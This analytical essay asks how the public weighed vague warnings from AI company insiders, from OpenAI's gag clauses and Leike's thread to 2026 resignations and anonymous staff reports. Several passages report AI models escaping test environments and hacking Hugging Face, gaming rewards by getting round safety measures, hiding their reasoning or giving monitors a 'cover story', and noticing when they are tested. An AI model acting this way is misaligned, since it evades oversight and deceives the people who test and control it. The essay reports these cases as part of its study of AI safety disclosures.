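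Like these bans, OpenAI's clauses suppressed criticism whose general position everyone could guess. The experiments suggest that some people would have become more willing to believe that OpenAI neglected safety simply because they learned that its former staff couldn't say so. After OpenAI released most of them from the clauses, the effect should have depended more on whether people already liked the company.

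This would be persuasion without evidence, since people learn nothing about dormitories from a ban on a speech about them. The effect may be weaker outside the laboratory. The students expected to hear a particular speech and were then denied it, whereas most of the public never expected to hear from OpenAI's former employees. The students were also giving opinions on campus policy, and people may respond differently to a factual question about a technology's risks.

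The gag clauses can indirectly affect how dangerous people think a model is, by making them trust the company less. Suppose a listener would give a new OpenAI model a 30 percent chance of being dangerous, but lowers that to 10 percent because Altman says the company has tested it thoroughly. If the clauses convince the listener to ignore his assurances, the estimate should return to 30 percent, but it shouldn't go higher without evidence about the model.

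Some evidence from people who had worked with OpenAI also favoured the company. In *Openness on OpenAI*, Aaronson described the OpenAI people he had met as "dead serious" about getting AI right for humanity. He admitted that he had mostly met people who cared about safety, and he thought outsiders were right to ask whether good intentions could survive bad incentives. His account is compatible with everything in the exit papers, because sincere researchers can work for a company whose lawyers write harsh contracts.

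### What the public noticed

It is hard to show that the clauses changed public opinion at all. Leike posted his thread on the same day that Vox first reported the agreements, four days after OpenAI launched GPT-4o and within a week of Sutskever's resignation. The actress Scarlett Johansson complained about a ChatGPT voice almost immediately afterward. A person who thought worse of OpenAI by June could have been reacting to any of these events.

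The thread and the report probably also made each other more persuasive. The clauses were a possible reason former employees were giving so few details, and readers could guess from Leike's complaint what sort of criticism the clauses might be suppressing.

Pollsters do not seem to have asked about the clauses between May and July 2024. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that campaigns for oversight of AI, surveyed Americans after OpenAI disbanded its safety team and found that 52 percent had an unfavourable opinion of the company, while 54 percent had a favourable opinion of Microsoft and 61 percent of Google. But the pollsters also showed people videos of GPT-4o, and nearly six in ten said that its demonstration and release made them more worried about AI. Without a similar poll from April, nobody can tell whether opinion of OpenAI had fallen, or why.

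Tech Newsday's *US voters strongly prefer a cautious approach to AI* (2024) reports another of the institute's polls, from late June, in which 75 percent of both Democrats and Republicans supported a "careful controlled approach" to AI. The question was about policy and whether to race China, so the result doesn't help measure the effect of the contracts.

### Who used the clauses, and to prove what

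Letters from members of Congress are better evidence of the clauses' influence, though a politician who cites a document may have made up their mind before reading it. Five senators, led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii, wrote to Altman on 22 July 2024 about whether the public could trust OpenAI, including its "fidelity to its public promises" (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). Their first question was whether the company would honour its promise to spend 20 percent of its computing power on safety. In the next two, they asked OpenAI to confirm that it would not enforce the exit terms' ban on criticism, and to give up other means of punishing critics, such as shutting them out of tender offers.

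The senators could ask about tender offers because Vox had described the practice in detail. They likewise based their question about computing power on the complaint in Leike's thread that was easiest to check. A question about his broader criticism of the company's culture would have been much easier for OpenAI to answer with a general assurance.

Grassley's objection was narrower. He worried that the agreements stopped staff from reporting problems to regulators. The whistleblowers asked for an SEC investigation on the same grounds, as ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reports. That objection would apply equally to a company whose technology was safe. Grassley wrote that he had been warning about restrictive agreements for over a decade, so he needed little persuading, but OpenAI gave him a prominent example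 in a new industry. In May 2025 he introduced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers. His letter to Altman doesn't mention Leike, which makes it one of the clearer signs that the agreements had an effect of their own, although he also cited press reports that OpenAI had rushed its safety tests of GPT-4o.

Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan made the strongest attempt to connect the clauses to safety. They told Altman that his board members and employees had repeatedly warned that OpenAI sacrificed safety for profit, "including by suppressing employees' ability to notify regulators and the public" (Warren and Trahan, 2024). They treated the gag as one way OpenAI neglected safety. This is reasonable if staff are an important check on the company, but it doesn't show that employees had found anything dangerous.

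For that, Warren and Trahan turned to other evidence, such as a report that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India before OpenAI's safety board approved it. They also quoted Leike's remark about shiny products, so we can't use their letter to separate the effect of his thread from that of the contracts. They also mixed up the warnings, writing that the employees behind the open letter had announced that they had "lost confidence" in OpenAI. The open letter named no company, and the words closely match what Kokotajlo had said about his own resignation.

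By 2025 people were citing the clauses mainly to argue for new laws. Bullock and Arnold (2025) opened an article on AI whistleblowers with the clauses, and wrote that OpenAI's quick apology came too late, because the Right to Warn letter followed within weeks.

In August 2026, Sayidali and colleagues still began their case for a federal law with Kokotajlo's choice between his equity and his freedom to speak. They needed a newer example to argue that companies were still silencing people, so they cited OpenAI's dismissal of a safety executive in January 2026, soon after she objected to a product launch. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. To show that the technology could be dangerous, they cited an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems.

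## Why did some unexplained warnings in 2026 spread further than others?

Jacob Coxon's resignation thread of September 2026 drew well over a hundred times as many views as the letter Mrinank Sharma had posted seven months earlier on leaving the same company, Anthropic. Neither man gave a fact that would let an outsider catch the company doing something wrong. Coxon's thread probably spread further mainly because his claim was much plainer, colleagues who still worked at Anthropic backed it under their own names within hours, and AI models had broken into a real company's systems that summer. Nobody can say how much each of these contributed, since they coincided, and it's even harder to tell how many readers the thread persuaded.

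### Sharma's letter

Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 and posted a letter on X saying that the "world is in peril". He mentioned AI, bioweapons and the state of the wider world, and said he would move back to Britain, write, study poetry and "become invisible". Press reports called the letter cryptic, and some mocked it.

On the three-level scale, "in peril" is a verdict, but on the world rather than on Anthropic. If someone left the invented company Northlake with the same words, Northlake wouldn't need to deny anything, because listeners couldn't tell whether the person was accusing it. People who worry about the state of the world leave careful companies as well as careless ones, so the letter is about equally likely whether or not Anthropic neglects safety (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

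It is unknown whether a contract limited what Sharma could say. He presumably had a confidentiality agreement. He didn't mention a non-disparagement clause, although Anthropic would probably have let him disclose one, given what McCandlish had promised in 2024. Even if a contract did limit him, he could have explained what peril in the world he meant without revealing anything about Anthropic, so at least that part of the vagueness looks like his own choice. He may also have had complaints about the company that he kept to himself.

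In the same week, an OpenAI researcher resigned over the company's decision to put adverts in ChatGPT. Advertising is a much less serious concern than a world in peril, but anyone could confirm that OpenAI had made the decision.

Sharma's letter got about 1 million views and 5,000 reposts in 48 hours, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Lichtenberg also found that no notable warning before Coxon's had set off a comparable political reaction.

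### Coxon's thread, post by post

Coxon, who was 27, had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text before developers refine its behaviour. He published seven posts on X just after 5 p.m. California time on Tuesday 8 September. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) dates them to Monday, but X includes the time of posting in each post's identification number, and these numbers correspond to Tuesday.

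Sources disagree more about how long Coxon had been at Anthropic. He told Axios four months, as Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, repeats a figure of about six weeks, "or at most a few months". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus defended Coxon on this point, although he thinks the extinction claims are absurd. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) says that people were spreading lies about Coxon's time at Anthropic, possibly based on an inaccurate AI-generated profile, and that Coxon had spent more than two years at OpenAI. Coxon's own figure is the best available, but nobody has published a document that settles the question. On any of these accounts, most of his inside experience came from OpenAI.

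In the first post, Coxon gives his work history, then says that neither company "is acting responsibly" and that both are racing to build self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". In the second, he predicts that AI systems will soon be able to hack anything and acquire real power. He bases this prediction on progress that "we have all witnessed", so he isn't claiming private knowledge.

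The third post contains the most information. Coxon says that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity before the decade is over, and that executives who choose sensible-sounding words for the press express fear in private. These are factual claims about what other people think and say. He names no executive and describes no conversation, so a stranger can't check them, but his former colleagues could.

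He then explains why they carry on. He says many people at OpenAI haven't taken in how much is at stake, while people at Anthropic have, but believe they must get there first because nobody else will act responsibly. His account of Anthropic comes close to naming a type of failure, in which a company that understands a danger talks itself into creating it. In the fifth post he argues that a private company shouldn't be making such a gamble at all. In the sixth he mentions the thread's only specific event, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, which was already public. He also suggests that preventing a global race may require a temporary ban on making models more capable. In the last post he asks researchers at AI companies whether they want to keep their heads down.

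The thread therefore contains no checkable details from inside either company. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but didn't call it fake.

### Nothing to leak about Anthropic

The day after the thread, Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried about what would happen later, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners" or skip steps in overseeing the models.

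Axios paraphrased the first part of this answer. Coxon was speaking only about what he had seen in four months in a job that wasn't about safety, so his answer isn't a general assurance about the company. He doesn't seem to have said the same of OpenAI.

Even so, Coxon's answer gives listeners good reason to think that he had no scandal at Anthropic to describe, rather than one that a contract stopped him from describing. If he had seen one and couldn't talk about it, he could have declined to answer. His thread probably lacks specifics about Anthropic because his complaint is about where the race will lead, and he can't give details of events that haven't happened.

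Many readers probably misunderstood the accusation that "neither company is acting responsibly." Coxon thinks that joining the race is irresponsible, even for a company that follows all of its own safety procedures. A reader who thinks the race is unavoidable could accept every fact he gives and still reject his conclusion.

It is still unknown whether any contract limited him. He harshly attacked both of his former employers, so any non-disparagement clause he had signed with either did not stop him. Confidentiality obligations would still have covered internal tests and unreleased models. He went slightly further in the interview than in the thread, saying that models now know when someone is testing them and that this is "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". He described a type of problem but did not name a model or a test.

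### What his colleagues confirmed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that evening that "Jacob is correct here" and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (making it reliably do what people intend) and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic research lead, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, possibly in the next few years, and that more senior employees were generally more concerned. Joe Benton, a safety researcher there, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

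Hubinger and Marks are good witnesses to the claim in the third post. They know their own beliefs and work with the people whose beliefs Coxon described, so they weren't simply repeating him. After their replies, it is hard to doubt that many people at Anthropic, including senior ones, think AI could kill everyone.

They confirmed less of the rest of what Coxon said. Hubinger's ten years run to 2036, whereas Coxon had spoken of the end of this decade. The statement that Anthropic "is trying its best" is also hard to reconcile with Coxon's judgment that it isn't acting responsibly. All of them work in the same field and have probably read the same arguments, so their agreement that extinction is possible is much weaker evidence than three separate investigations would be.

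Hubinger's remark about the missing plan is in some ways more damaging than anything in the thread. It identifies something Anthropic lacks, and the company could refute it by publishing a plan that outside experts found convincing. Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology, had already heard former employees make claims like Coxon's and found the replies more shocking than the resignation.

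In a note to readers, Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) called the situation self-evidently scary but admitted that "these vague warnings are impossible to validate or appraise". Axios still thought it reckless not to take the speakers seriously, because they had seen models the public hadn't, and because dozens of insiders had sounded increasingly worried to its reporters over several months. The first reason appeals to source credibility, while the second is closer to evidence, although readers had to trust Axios for it.

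### Why this one spread

A stranger could repeat Coxon's message in one sentence, but not Sharma's. This explains much of the difference in how far their warnings spread, but not all of it, because others had been just as plain. Geoffrey Hinton, who was far more eminent than Coxon, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely, and put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent. Garfinkle (2026), in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, argues that the message was old and that people had finally become scared enough to believe it. This may be right, but proving it would take evidence other than the thread's popularity that people were more frightened in September than before.

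Events over the summer could have frightened listeners. OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems without permission. These incidents gave listeners the kind of specifics that Coxon left out. Marks cited them, pointing to models "from multiple developers" that had hacked into real companies without being asked. When Sharma wrote in February, he had no comparable incident to cite.

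But the incidents had probably not reached most of the public. In the focus groups that Engagious ran in August, most participants hadn't heard of the Hugging Face attack. Journalists, politicians and heavy users of X had heard of it, which may have mattered more because they strongly influence what everyone else sees.

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Nolan gives a later count of more than 1,300. The signatories wrote after the Hugging Face attack, were far more numerous and senior than Coxon and his three supporters, and mostly still had jobs to lose. Yet by Lichtenberg's account, their letter drew a much weaker response than Coxon's warning. So neither the incidents nor the backing of well-known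 insiders was enough to make a warning go viral. The letter made a carefully worded policy request, and nobody had resigned over it. Coxon had just quit when he said in September that the technology could kill everyone, and the colleagues he had left behind said he was right.

The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, thinks that these replies made the thread go viral. The timing makes this possible. Going by the posts' identification numbers, Hubinger replied about 83 minutes after Coxon's first post, Benton after three and a half hours, and Marks after a little over six. About 23 hours after Coxon posted it, the first post had more than 115 million views. But nobody seems to have published an hourly count, so it's unclear whether the post took off before or after Hubinger's reply. Marks and Benton could also have spoken up because they saw how many people were already reading.

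Coxon also had help from the press. According to paddo, the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive quoting him 18 minutes before the thread appeared, and three accounts that focus on AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. People with something to announce often brief a newspaper first, though some critics treated this as a sign of a hidden campaign. The early publicity probably gave the thread a fast start, but it doesn't explain the next hundred million views well, since plenty of announcements get an exclusive in a major newspaper and are soon forgotten.

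The week was also unusually favourable. On the Sunday before, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published an essay saying he favoured slowing down. On the Tuesday itself, OpenAI told reporters about a mathematical breakthrough and said it had begun training a much more powerful model on 28 August. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, at valuations in the trillions of dollars. Reporters covering those stories had an obvious reason to mention a researcher who had just quit.

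Luck surely explains some of the rest. A post that does well early gets shown to more people, so small differences in the first hour can become very large by the next day. The most plausible explanation is that the thread spread mainly because of its plain claim and the colleagues' replies, and that the summer's incidents kept people from dismissing it as science fiction. This is a judgement, since there is only one thread of this size to study.

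### How many people it persuaded

The most quoted figure is for Coxon's first post alone, which had passed 150 million views by the afternoon of 10 September, according to Forlini (2026). paddo recorded 169 million on the 13th. Leike's resignation post had drawn 6.1 million. The Associated Press report published by ABC7 San Francisco as *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) said that Coxon's posts "reached more than 100 million people overnight", but X counts a view each time a post appears on a screen, so one person can account for several. Many of those people presumably scrolled past.

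Far fewer people saw the rest of the thread. The third post, which is about insiders' private fears and contains most of what Coxon had to say, had 24.1 million views when Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) reproduced it on 10 September. That was about a sixth of the first post's total. Most of the audience on X saw only the first post's verdict, unless they read about the rest in the news.

Likes and reposts are no better as a measure of agreement. By 13 September the first post had about one like for every 200 views and one repost for every 1,000. Sharma's letter had roughly one repost for every 200 views, which would mean its readers were five times as likely to pass it on. The figures for Sharma are rough and second-hand, and his early readers were probably mostly people who already followed AI safety. But they illustrate how a post can reach many more people even when each reader is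 less likely to share it.

Polls could in principle measure the thread's effect better if they asked the same question shortly before and after 8 September, and preferably also asked who had seen the thread. No published poll seems to have isolated the effect this way. Polls had found majorities worried about AI long before September, so a worried majority in October is not evidence of Coxon's influence.

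Even a good pair of polls might miss a real effect. Suppose that 10 million American adults read the thread properly and a quarter of them changed their minds. That would be a large effect for seven posts, but those 2.5 million people are only about 1 percent of American adults. Two ordinary polls of 1,000 people each can differ by about four points by chance. If a poll did show a ten-point jump, the change could not be attributed to the thread alone, because there was other AI news that month.

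How much the thread *should* have changed a reader's mind depends on what the reader already knew. Nolan recalls a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly bad. When researchers were asked specifically about people losing control of advanced AI, the typical answer was 10 percent, close to Hubinger's figure. Readers who knew this learned little from Coxon about what experts fear, but those who had assumed that talk of extinction was marketing learned a lot, particularly from the replies.

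Marcus liked the thread for reporting what people at the two companies were thinking, which he thought Coxon was well placed to do, but he regarded other parts of it as speculation outside Coxon's expertise. He complained that the media rarely make this distinction. It is a sensible one, because a listener can trust Coxon completely about his colleagues' fears and still need other evidence about whether those fears are justified.

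Forlini complained, more practically, that the thread left readers anxious without telling them what to do. This is a little unfair, since Coxon mentioned a temporary ban and appealed directly to researchers. But he gave ordinary readers nothing to do, and disaster researchers would expect many of them to believe the warning and not act on it.

### What companies and politicians did next

Politicians responded to Coxon's thread within two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed banning the development of "out-of-control" models. Senator Bernie Sanders, who is often mentioned alongside them, was already working on a bill to pause AI development before Coxon posted, but the thread gave him a better opportunity to promote it. No such pause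 had become law by early December.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September and told CNN the next day, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." According to paddo, the essay opens with two of Coxon's concerns, AI that improves itself and the attack on Hugging Face. But Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", whereas Coxon had said that a temporary ban might be necessary. Amodei accepted much of Coxon's view of the risks but left Anthropic to decide how fast to move, the arrangement Coxon had resigned over.

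Amodei could easily have written much the same essay if Coxon had stayed. The July letter had already asked for pacing, Pachocki had endorsed slowing down two days before Coxon resigned, and Amodei had the same incidents to explain to the public and to future shareholders. But the essay came four days after the thread, and he may well have hurried it or changed it in response.

OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some of their work after the summer's break-ins, before Coxon was publicly known. By November, OpenAI had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. Neither company is known to have cited the thread as a reason. Anthropic still sold its shares to the public that month, so the warning didn't keep investors away.

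### Two dozen people without names

On 24 November, Axios published a warning from far more people, all of them unnamed. In *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), more than two dozen sources said that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models so powerful that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely.

After that verdict, the sources described several types of failure, which neither Sharma nor Coxon did in any detail. They said the models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Models trained by rewarding success were getting better at cheating to earn the reward, including by getting round safety measures. Researchers had long relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch it misbehaving, but the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or produced a "cover story" for whoever was checking. Staff were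 debating whether to keep future models for internal use, and some wanted to stop training new ones altogether.

The report still lacks details that could be checked, such as which models were hard to contain, or what happened in any one test and when. "Many employees" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of them. Two dozen sources can't establish which, because the companies employ thousands of people between them, some of the sources were outside the companies, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. The number of sources also doesn't show how many separate observations the report is based on. If ten of them had watched or heard about the same alarming test, their accounts would count for little more than one.

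Axios doesn't say why its sources stayed anonymous. Current employees almost certainly have confidentiality agreements, and describing how an unreleased model behaves in tests would probably break one. Anonymity makes them less likely to be caught, though it doesn't make the disclosure legal. They may just as well have feared for their jobs or wanted to spare their colleagues. Nobody outside Axios can tell whether a contract or a given source's own caution kept the details out. The reporter may also have left out details to protect a source.

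Anonymity seems to have let these people say more about what was going wrong, but it also hid nearly everything listeners use to judge a speaker. Readers of the November report had to trust that Axios had found knowledgeable sources, whereas readers of Coxon's thread could look up his career and argue about it, and Hubinger staked his reputation on a number.

Public facts supported some of what the insiders said. Mills notes that an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, so the companies clearly had much stronger models than those they were selling. Unreleased models had also carried out the attack on Hugging Face, which shows that at least some had escaped control during a test. Readers had to trust the insiders on whether the newest models were worse.

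The report had no public view counter, so its reach can't be compared with the thread's, but both companies responded to it. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to the new safety requirements. Anthropic's said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the hardest safety work was still ahead and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. In the statements Axios printed, neither company denied that its staff were worried or that its strongest models were hard to control. Either could have done so without revealing a secret, although a company that had just sold shares to the public would have needed to be very sure the denial was true.

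## What happened when the missing details later came out?

In the best-documented cases where someone made a serious charge without giving details, the details that later came out supported at least part of the charge. Their effect depended largely on whether anyone still had a decision to make.

### The board that gave no examples

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. In its announcement that day, OpenAI (2023) said the board had concluded, after a "deliberative review process", that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which made it harder for the directors to do their job. The announcement named a type of failure but gave no example, so readers couldn't tell whether Altman had hidden something serious or failed to mention something minor.

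The people with the most at stake asked for examples and didn't get them. Gizmodo reported that even Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI, couldn't find out why the board had removed Altman. By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned (The Irish Times, *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*, 2023). In the letter, they told the directors that "you have never provided any written evidence" (InformationWeek, *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*). Investors were also pressing the board to give way. Altman was back within days, and Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the four directors who had removed him, left the board.

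With little explanation from the directors, other people offered their own. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff he could say "definitively" that the decision had nothing to do with malfeasance, finances, safety or security, and blamed a breakdown in communication. Emmett Shear, whom the board appointed interim chief executive that weekend, also ruled out a specific disagreement about safety as the reason, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*. Elon Musk shared an anonymous letter, supposedly from former employees, that contained oddly specific accusations. Gizmodo found no evidence that it was genuine.

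The written evidence did exist. Ilya Sutskever testified in May 2026, in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that while he was the company's chief scientist and a director he had spent about a year gathering evidence that Altman had shown a "consistent pattern of lying". He had put it in a document for the board, he said. In an earlier deposition he had said the document was 52 pages long, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Yet Sutskever had also signed the staff letter, which complained that written evidence was missing.

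Ortutay and O'Brien report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (2026) that Sutskever said he changed sides to try to keep the company from being destroyed. He didn't say he had stopped believing the charge, though many people must have taken his signature in 2023 as a retraction. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, signed too. Sutskever said the two of them had discussed removing Altman "for a long time", and Murati said in recorded testimony that Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite, as Khaleej Times reported in *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

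The 747 signatures are a poor measure of how many people disbelieved the board, because employees had other reasons to sign. They feared the company would collapse, and some feared losing a chance to sell equity worth millions, according to a passage from Karen Hao's book about OpenAI that Slashdot quotes.

Employees who concluded that the board had no evidence were reasoning like the buyer of Grossman's unlabelled box of apples. Their inference was wrong but fair, because the directors seemed free to explain themselves. No publicly known contract barred them from doing so. Legal advice or a wish to protect executives who had confided in them may have kept them quiet, but outsiders can't tell. Their reasons may also have been hard to explain. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. A pattern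 is hard to put into a press release, since each incident may look trivial alone. Still, describing two or three incidents would have given Nadella something to ask Altman about.

### Toner's examples

Toner gave some examples in a podcast released on 28 May 2024, six months after the dismissal. It was her first long interview since an investigation into the affair had closed, according to Fortune (2024). She said the board had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had launched. She also said Altman hadn't told the directors that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, while claiming to have no financial interest in the company. And she said he had several times given them inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes.

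Other directors could confirm or deny the first claim, and company records should show who owned the fund. The claim about safety processes is the most serious of the three and the hardest to check, because Toner didn't say which processes she meant or what Altman had said about them. So even after she gave examples, the claim that mattered most to people worried about AI remained close to a vague warning.

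People can also disagree about how much the checkable claims matter. OpenAI had presented ChatGPT as a research preview and did not expect it to become a sensation, so someone could accept that the board heard about it on Twitter and still consider this a minor lapse. But the details at least made that disagreement possible. *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show* examines her claims one at a time, which nobody could have done with the announcement of November 2023.

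Her account is hard to reconcile with Lightcap's assurance that the decision had nothing to do with safety. Shear's narrower statement could still be true, because directors can object to someone misinforming them about safety without disagreeing with him about safety policy.

Some people who knew the details didn't think they justified dismissing Altman. The law firm WilmerHale investigated, interviewing those involved and reading thousands of documents. In March 2024 OpenAI reported the firm's conclusion that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. OpenAI published only a summary, so outsiders couldn't see which incidents the lawyers had weighed.

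The details improved the former directors' reputation with some journalists. A commentary in Fortune (2024) recalled that, without clear reasons, it had looked as if "a bunch of clumsy amateurs" had wronged Altman, and said that people now knew a lot more. A year later, two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published *The OpenAI Files*, a long collection of documented concerns about the company's leadership and safety culture, as Fortune (2025) reported. But nobody seems to have polled employees or the public before and after these disclosures, and Altman kept his job.

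Credibility still mattered a great deal when the witnesses testified under oath. *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports that a former director spoke of a "toxic culture of lying". Altman replied that there had been misunderstandings and that "I was not trying to deceive the board" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, said that the trial came down to "who the jurors are going to believe" (Bloomberg Law, *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility*, 2026).

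The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026). The jurors were hearing Musk's claim that Altman and others had betrayed OpenAI's charitable mission, so their verdict doesn't show that they thought Altman had been candid with his board in 2023.

It's hard to know whether the same details would have changed the outcome if the board had published them on the first day. Staff and investors were asking for them, and some might have hesitated before backing Altman. But Sutskever and Murati already knew a great deal and still supported his return once the company seemed likely to collapse. The details would probably have had the most effect in the first few hours, before most of the staff had committed themselves in writing. By the time Toner spoke, the directors who had made the charge could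 no longer act on it.

### What happened to the 20 percent

The details behind Jan Leike's complaint that his team was "struggling for compute" came out four days later. On 21 May, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team's work said it had never received the computing power OpenAI had promised. Leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for graphics processing units, the specialised chips used to train and run AI models.

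OpenAI set the team's budget every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity in between. The sources said managers routinely rejected these requests. Bob McGrew, a vice president of research, usually delivered the refusals, and Murati and others took part in the decisions. The team published some research, but one source said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas.

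This is far more than Leike had disclosed, and it gives outsiders names and a procedure to ask about. It still contains no figures for how much computing power the team received or how many requests it made. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn.

The promise was also vaguer than it sounded. In July 2023 OpenAI had said it would devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team how to calculate this. It could have meant 20 percent each year, 5 percent a year for four years, or very little at first and most in the fourth year.

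If the commitment meant 5 percent a year, the team should have received only about 4 percent of the July 2023 total by the time Leike left, ten months later. All of Kahn's sources said it got nothing close to 20 percent, but that would be true even if OpenAI had been on schedule. The refusals are better evidence, because a company trying to reach 20 percent would have little reason to keep turning down a team so far below it. Once OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, it could no longer give the team the rest.

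Altman later described the promise differently. On 1 August 2024, after senators asked about it, he wrote on X that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20 percent of its computing resources to safety work "across the entire company". That would be generous if kept, but OpenAI would decide what counted as safety work, so outsiders would find this commitment even harder to check than the original.

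Five of Kahn's sources supported Leike's account and said the shortages had become worse after Altman's dismissal and return in November 2023. Sutskever stopped working with the team at that point, which left it without anyone influential enough to argue successfully for its share of the chips. But another source said the team had had these problems from the start. If so, Leike understated how long the problem had lasted when he spoke of "the past few months".

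It is uncertain how much corroboration this provides, because the sources may have been teammates who heard about the refusals from one another. They had the same reasons as Leike to resent the decisions. They also took some risk in talking, as they told Kahn they feared losing their jobs, their vested equity or both.

Kahn's report makes it very likely that Leike was right about computing power. It gives less support to his broader charge that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Chips were scarce throughout the industry, and Kahn doesn't say how often OpenAI refused requests from its other research teams. If it refused every team, the refusals would show little more than a shortage. But OpenAI had promised this team special treatment, and breaking that promise suggests that its leaders cared less about the work than they had said.

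### The emails before the break-in

On 29 September 2026 the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the company's models broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face. The employees worried that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time, and the company added no safeguards, according to the version syndicated in Business Standard, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The reporters had seen the messages, so the account didn't depend entirely on anyone's memory. The employees stayed anonymous because OpenAI hadn't authorised them to discuss sensitive matters publicly.

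In the article, independent security researchers also said they had found flaws that let them read OpenAI employees' internal communications, and others that could have exposed the company's code and customers' conversations with ChatGPT. They said OpenAI had at first ignored their reports. Drew Pusateri, a company spokesman, replied that OpenAI took every safety report seriously and acted at once on flaws reported by outside researchers, but needed to improve faster, according to a Chinese account of the article by 杨 (2026), *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*.

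Executives who put a release date ahead of better monitoring in 2026 were acting much like Leike had accused the company of acting in 2024. But the emails do not prove that he was right then, because his charge was about the period up to May 2024 and they concern other models, other tests and partly other people. Employees said that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made most day-to-day security decisions. Stuckey joined five months after Leike left.

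A company can also become careless after its critics leave. Leike, Sutskever and several other safety researchers, who were among the people most likely to object to a rushed test, left in 2024. Their departures could partly explain the findings of 2026, which would then be weaker evidence of how the company behaved before they left.

Details about a company's later conduct should still change a listener's mind a little about an earlier warning, because companies' habits tend to last. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that OpenAI did or didn't neglect safety in 2024. If it did, the listener sees a 70 percent chance that it was also neglecting safety in 2026. If it didn't, the listener puts that chance at 40 percent, since competition might have made it careless in the meantime. Learning for certain that OpenAI neglected safety in 2026 would then raise the listener's belief in the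 2024 charge from 50 to 64 percent (a likelihood ratio of 1.75). A single email from early 2024 in which an executive gave the same answer could easily count for more.

Another reason for caution is that reporters went looking for ignored warnings after the models had escaped, and in any large company somebody has probably warned about almost everything. Employees may have sent equally worried emails about tests in which nothing went wrong, and newspapers wouldn't have reported them. The two employees deserve credit for identifying the right area in advance, but the published account doesn't establish that the monitoring they wanted would have stopped the attack.

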